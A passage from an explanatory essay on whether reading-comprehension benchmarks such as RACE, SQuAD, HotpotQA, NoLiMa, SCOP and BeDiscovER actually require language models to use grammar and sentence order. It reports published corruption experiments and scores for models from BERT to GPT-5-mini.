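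But a model could answer the second question by picking the place the princess goes to in the last sentence, without linking anything. The paper suggests first asking who escaped and from where. A model that names the forest but can't answer these simpler questions has probably taken a shortcut. The paper argues only that the theory helps designers decide what to ask, not that a model must read the way people do.

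Dunietz and colleagues think test designers should start with the content of a text instead of looking for difficult kinds of reasoning. They compare looking for difficulty to training as a sprinter by copying the hardest-looking exercises in the gym. Question writers also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and exams written for people have the same gap. For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose systematically asking where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes each event, and why the characters act as they do.

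They tried this on two stories from RACE, writing 201 multiple-choice questions that ask for each piece of information in at least two ways. In one story, a man offers to guide Mr. Green to a hotel but tricks him into driving to the man's own house. One question asks how the man's directions turned out. The correct answer is that the directions the man gave led to where the man wanted to go. The other three options replace "the man" with "Mr. Green" in one or both places, so the options differ only in who did what.

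XLNet, a network similar to BERT, had scored 81.75% on the ordinary RACE test.

| | XLNet | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| All versions of a question right | 20% | 4% | 93% |

XLNet scored 27% of the way from chance to human performance on single questions, and 18% when it had to answer every version correctly. Two stories are a small sample, and the unfamiliar style of the questions probably lowered XLNet's score. The writers also filled the wrong options with words from the passage, so the low score could reflect reliance on word matching as much as an inability to follow a story. But people had little trouble with the same options, and the example shows how a question can depend on grammar even in an ordinary school text.

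### Corrupting the repaired tests

Several existing tests were built to fix the weaknesses of SQuAD 1.1 and similar datasets. Sugawara and colleagues included three of them in their experiments, so we can check whether the changes made grammar or order matter more. The table shows how much of its original score BERT kept, as a share, without correction for guessing.

| Test | Repair | Function words deleted | Words shuffled within sentences | Sentences shuffled |
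|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | None | 88% | 68% | 99% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Unanswerable questions | 90% | 79% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts | 88% | 68% | 84% |
| SWAG | Filtering by classifiers | 97% | 94% | One sentence only |

On these figures, none of the repairs made BERT more dependent on function words. SQuAD 2.0 looks better if we count only its answerable questions, where retention without function words is 79%, but some of the lost points came from BERT declining to answer. Retention on SWAG is high largely because BERT could often judge the answer options without the corrupted sentence.

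Shuffling the order of sentences lowers BERT's score much more on HotpotQA than on SQuAD 1.1, but deleting function words or shuffling the words within sentences lowers it by almost exactly the same share on both. Requiring two facts to answer a question doesn't make either fact harder to extract from its sentence.

Many questions in such tests don't require two facts. Two 2019 studies, one by Min and colleagues and one by Chen and Durrett, found that models could answer questions of this type from a single paragraph (both cited in Sugawara and colleagues, 2021). A model may also find each fact separately without connecting them, which Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning. They designed MuSiQue (2022) to prevent this by building questions in which each step depends on the answer to the one before. This should make it a more valid test of combining facts, but it doesn't ensure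 that the questions require grammar, since a model might complete every step by matching words.

Another repair is to have people write questions that a model gets wrong. Bartolo and colleagues did this for extractive questions in 2020, and ANLI was built the same way for natural language inference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that deleting nouns hurts performance far more on ANLI than on MNLI, but deleting determiners has little effect on either. Writers can defeat a model with obscure facts or fine details, so the harder questions they produce don't necessarily depend on function words.

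Synthetic tests can be designed so that those words determine the answer, as in the football reports where "almost" changes who scored. A model can still pass such a test for the wrong reason. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, trained a RoBERTa model on SQuAD plus 500 original and 500 edited reports. When the model answered correctly on the original version of a new report, it also answered correctly 94% of the time after the researchers added an adverb such as "almost".

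They then moved the adverb to a place where it leaves the answer unchanged, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away." The model answered 0.03% of these questions correctly. It had learned to ignore any sentence with such an adverb in it, which works as long as "almost" always means that there was no goal. This weakens the more encouraging result from their earlier study, in which a BERT model scored 98% after similar training.

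Schlegel and colleagues conclude that a synthetic test can show that a model lacks a skill but can't prove that it has one, and they advise against training on examples from the test. Their control suggests that a test should also pair every edit that changes the answer with one that uses the same word but leaves the answer unchanged.

### Removing shared words

The tests below are newer, but most of their published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

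*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) hides one fact in a long text and asks about it in different words. For example, the text might mention that Ines lives next to the Rijksmuseum, and the question might be which character has been to Amsterdam. Searching the text for the question's words would not find the fact. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts but only 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens.

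Small models do far worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reported that Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. With the paper's method for directing a model's attention to relevant text, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, so part of the difficulty is evidently finding the fact.

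Avoiding shared words prevents the simplest form of word matching, but it doesn't make grammar necessary. Someone who reads "Rijksmuseum the to next lives Ines" can still say who has probably been to Amsterdam. Sentence order matters even less, because the surrounding text consists of random snippets from books.

The November paper also includes a kind of deletion experiment, which tested both models on text shortened by the word-deleting program LLMLingua-2. The table shows average accuracy across all text lengths for NoLiMa and for QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task.

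| Model | NoLiMa, full text | NoLiMa, words deleted | QA-1, full text | QA-1, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 19.7% | 79.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1% | 10.4% | 77.5% | 49.1% |

The models keep 65–69% of their scores on NoLiMa and 63–64% on QA-1, so the lack of shared words didn't make them more sensitive to the deletion. But LLMLingua-2 can also delete content words. If it removed the museum or the name, no model could have answered, and the result would have nothing to do with grammar.

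*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticizes hidden-fact tests in general because a sentence unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find and the task is a poor stand-in for real reading. For its own test, people who had read a book wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about it, one true and one false. Because the statements in a pair share most of their words, matching those words with the text does little to show which statement is true.

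### Checking the evidence as well as the answer

A test can also require the model to identify the sentences that support its answer. In SCOP, Xiao and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the model named exactly the right supporting sentences. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with about 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the questions | Supporting sentences needed | Correct sentences named |
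|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | One | 97–99% |
| NewsQA | One | 84–89% |
| HotpotQA | Several | 45–63% |
| RACE | Several | 32–46% |
| MuSiQue | Several | 11–31% |

The models gave a right answer with the wrong support in 2–5% of cases when one sentence was enough to answer the question, and in 13–23% when several were needed. An ordinary test would have counted all of these answers as correct.

Some answers may have deserved credit even though their evidence was marked wrong. A model that cites one sentence too many gets no credit for its evidence, and the reference sentences for RACE came partly from GPT-4o-mini. A model can also find the right sentence by matching words, which is probably easy on SQuAD. Checking the evidence is therefore better at exposing answers that come from memory or from the answer options than at exposing answers reached without using grammar.

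*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) combines this idea with NoLiMa, requiring models to cite the sentence that contains the hidden fact. In one version, a second sentence contradicts a real-world fact, for instance by placing the Rijksmuseum in Paris. A model that follows the text should give a different answer from one that relies on prior knowledge, so the test doesn't depend on guessing what was in the training data.

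### Questions that depend on a whole document

*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,934 questions about legal cases, company reports, software and records of computer games, with texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. One task is to work out the rules of a game from a record of the game. Another is to trace calls from one function to another through several files of a program. GPT-4.1 had the best average score, 59.2%. Its scores ranged from 33% for tracing function calls to 90% for calculating financial measures.

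These questions seem to require reading more of the text than SQuAD's do. Giving the models only the parts that a search program selected as relevant generally lowered their scores, and keeping more of the middle of a document raised them. In SQuAD, by contrast, the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer about three-quarters of the time.

A question that requires more text does not necessarily require grammar. To calculate a company's profit margin, a model has to find two numbers in a long report and divide one by the other, and the order of the words around them may hardly matter. Length also causes errors by itself. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. A low score on a long document is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to understand how the document's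 parts fit together. Asking the same questions about a shortened document that keeps all the necessary evidence would help show whether length caused the errors.

### Testing the connections between sentences

*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tests some of these skills directly, on both short and long texts. One task is to identify what "just" means in a given sentence. NLTK's stopword list includes "just", so the usual deletion of function words would remove the word being tested. GPT-5-mini chose the right meaning about two-thirds of the time. In another task, models had to identify how two pieces of text are related, such as whether the second contrasts with the first. GPT-5-mini scored 36–57% depending on the set of texts, compared with 65–83% for the best system trained on the task. Some of that gap may exist because the trained system had learned the annotators' conventions and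 GPT-5-mini had not.

A third task gives models the shuffled sentences of a text and asks for the original order. These are the percentages of texts that they restored perfectly:

| Texts | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 75.7 | 77.1 | 89.1 |
| NeurIPS abstracts | 58.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| arXiv abstracts | 55.0 | 46.6 | 62.6 |
| Film plots | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
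| NSF abstracts | 17.8 | 15.7 | 30.6 |

The scoring accepts only the original order, though some sentences could be swapped without harm, so these figures probably understate the models' grasp of order.

This ability makes it harder to check a test by shuffling its sentences. A model that can put three out of four short stories back in order could still score well on shuffled ones, even if every question depended on the order of events. To rule this out, a designer needs passages whose original order a reader can't infer. The boat passage would qualify if it said "Ines sailed to Vik" and "Ines sailed to Moss", with no pronoun to suggest which sentence came first. After a shuffle, a model could only guess that she had sailed to Vik first.
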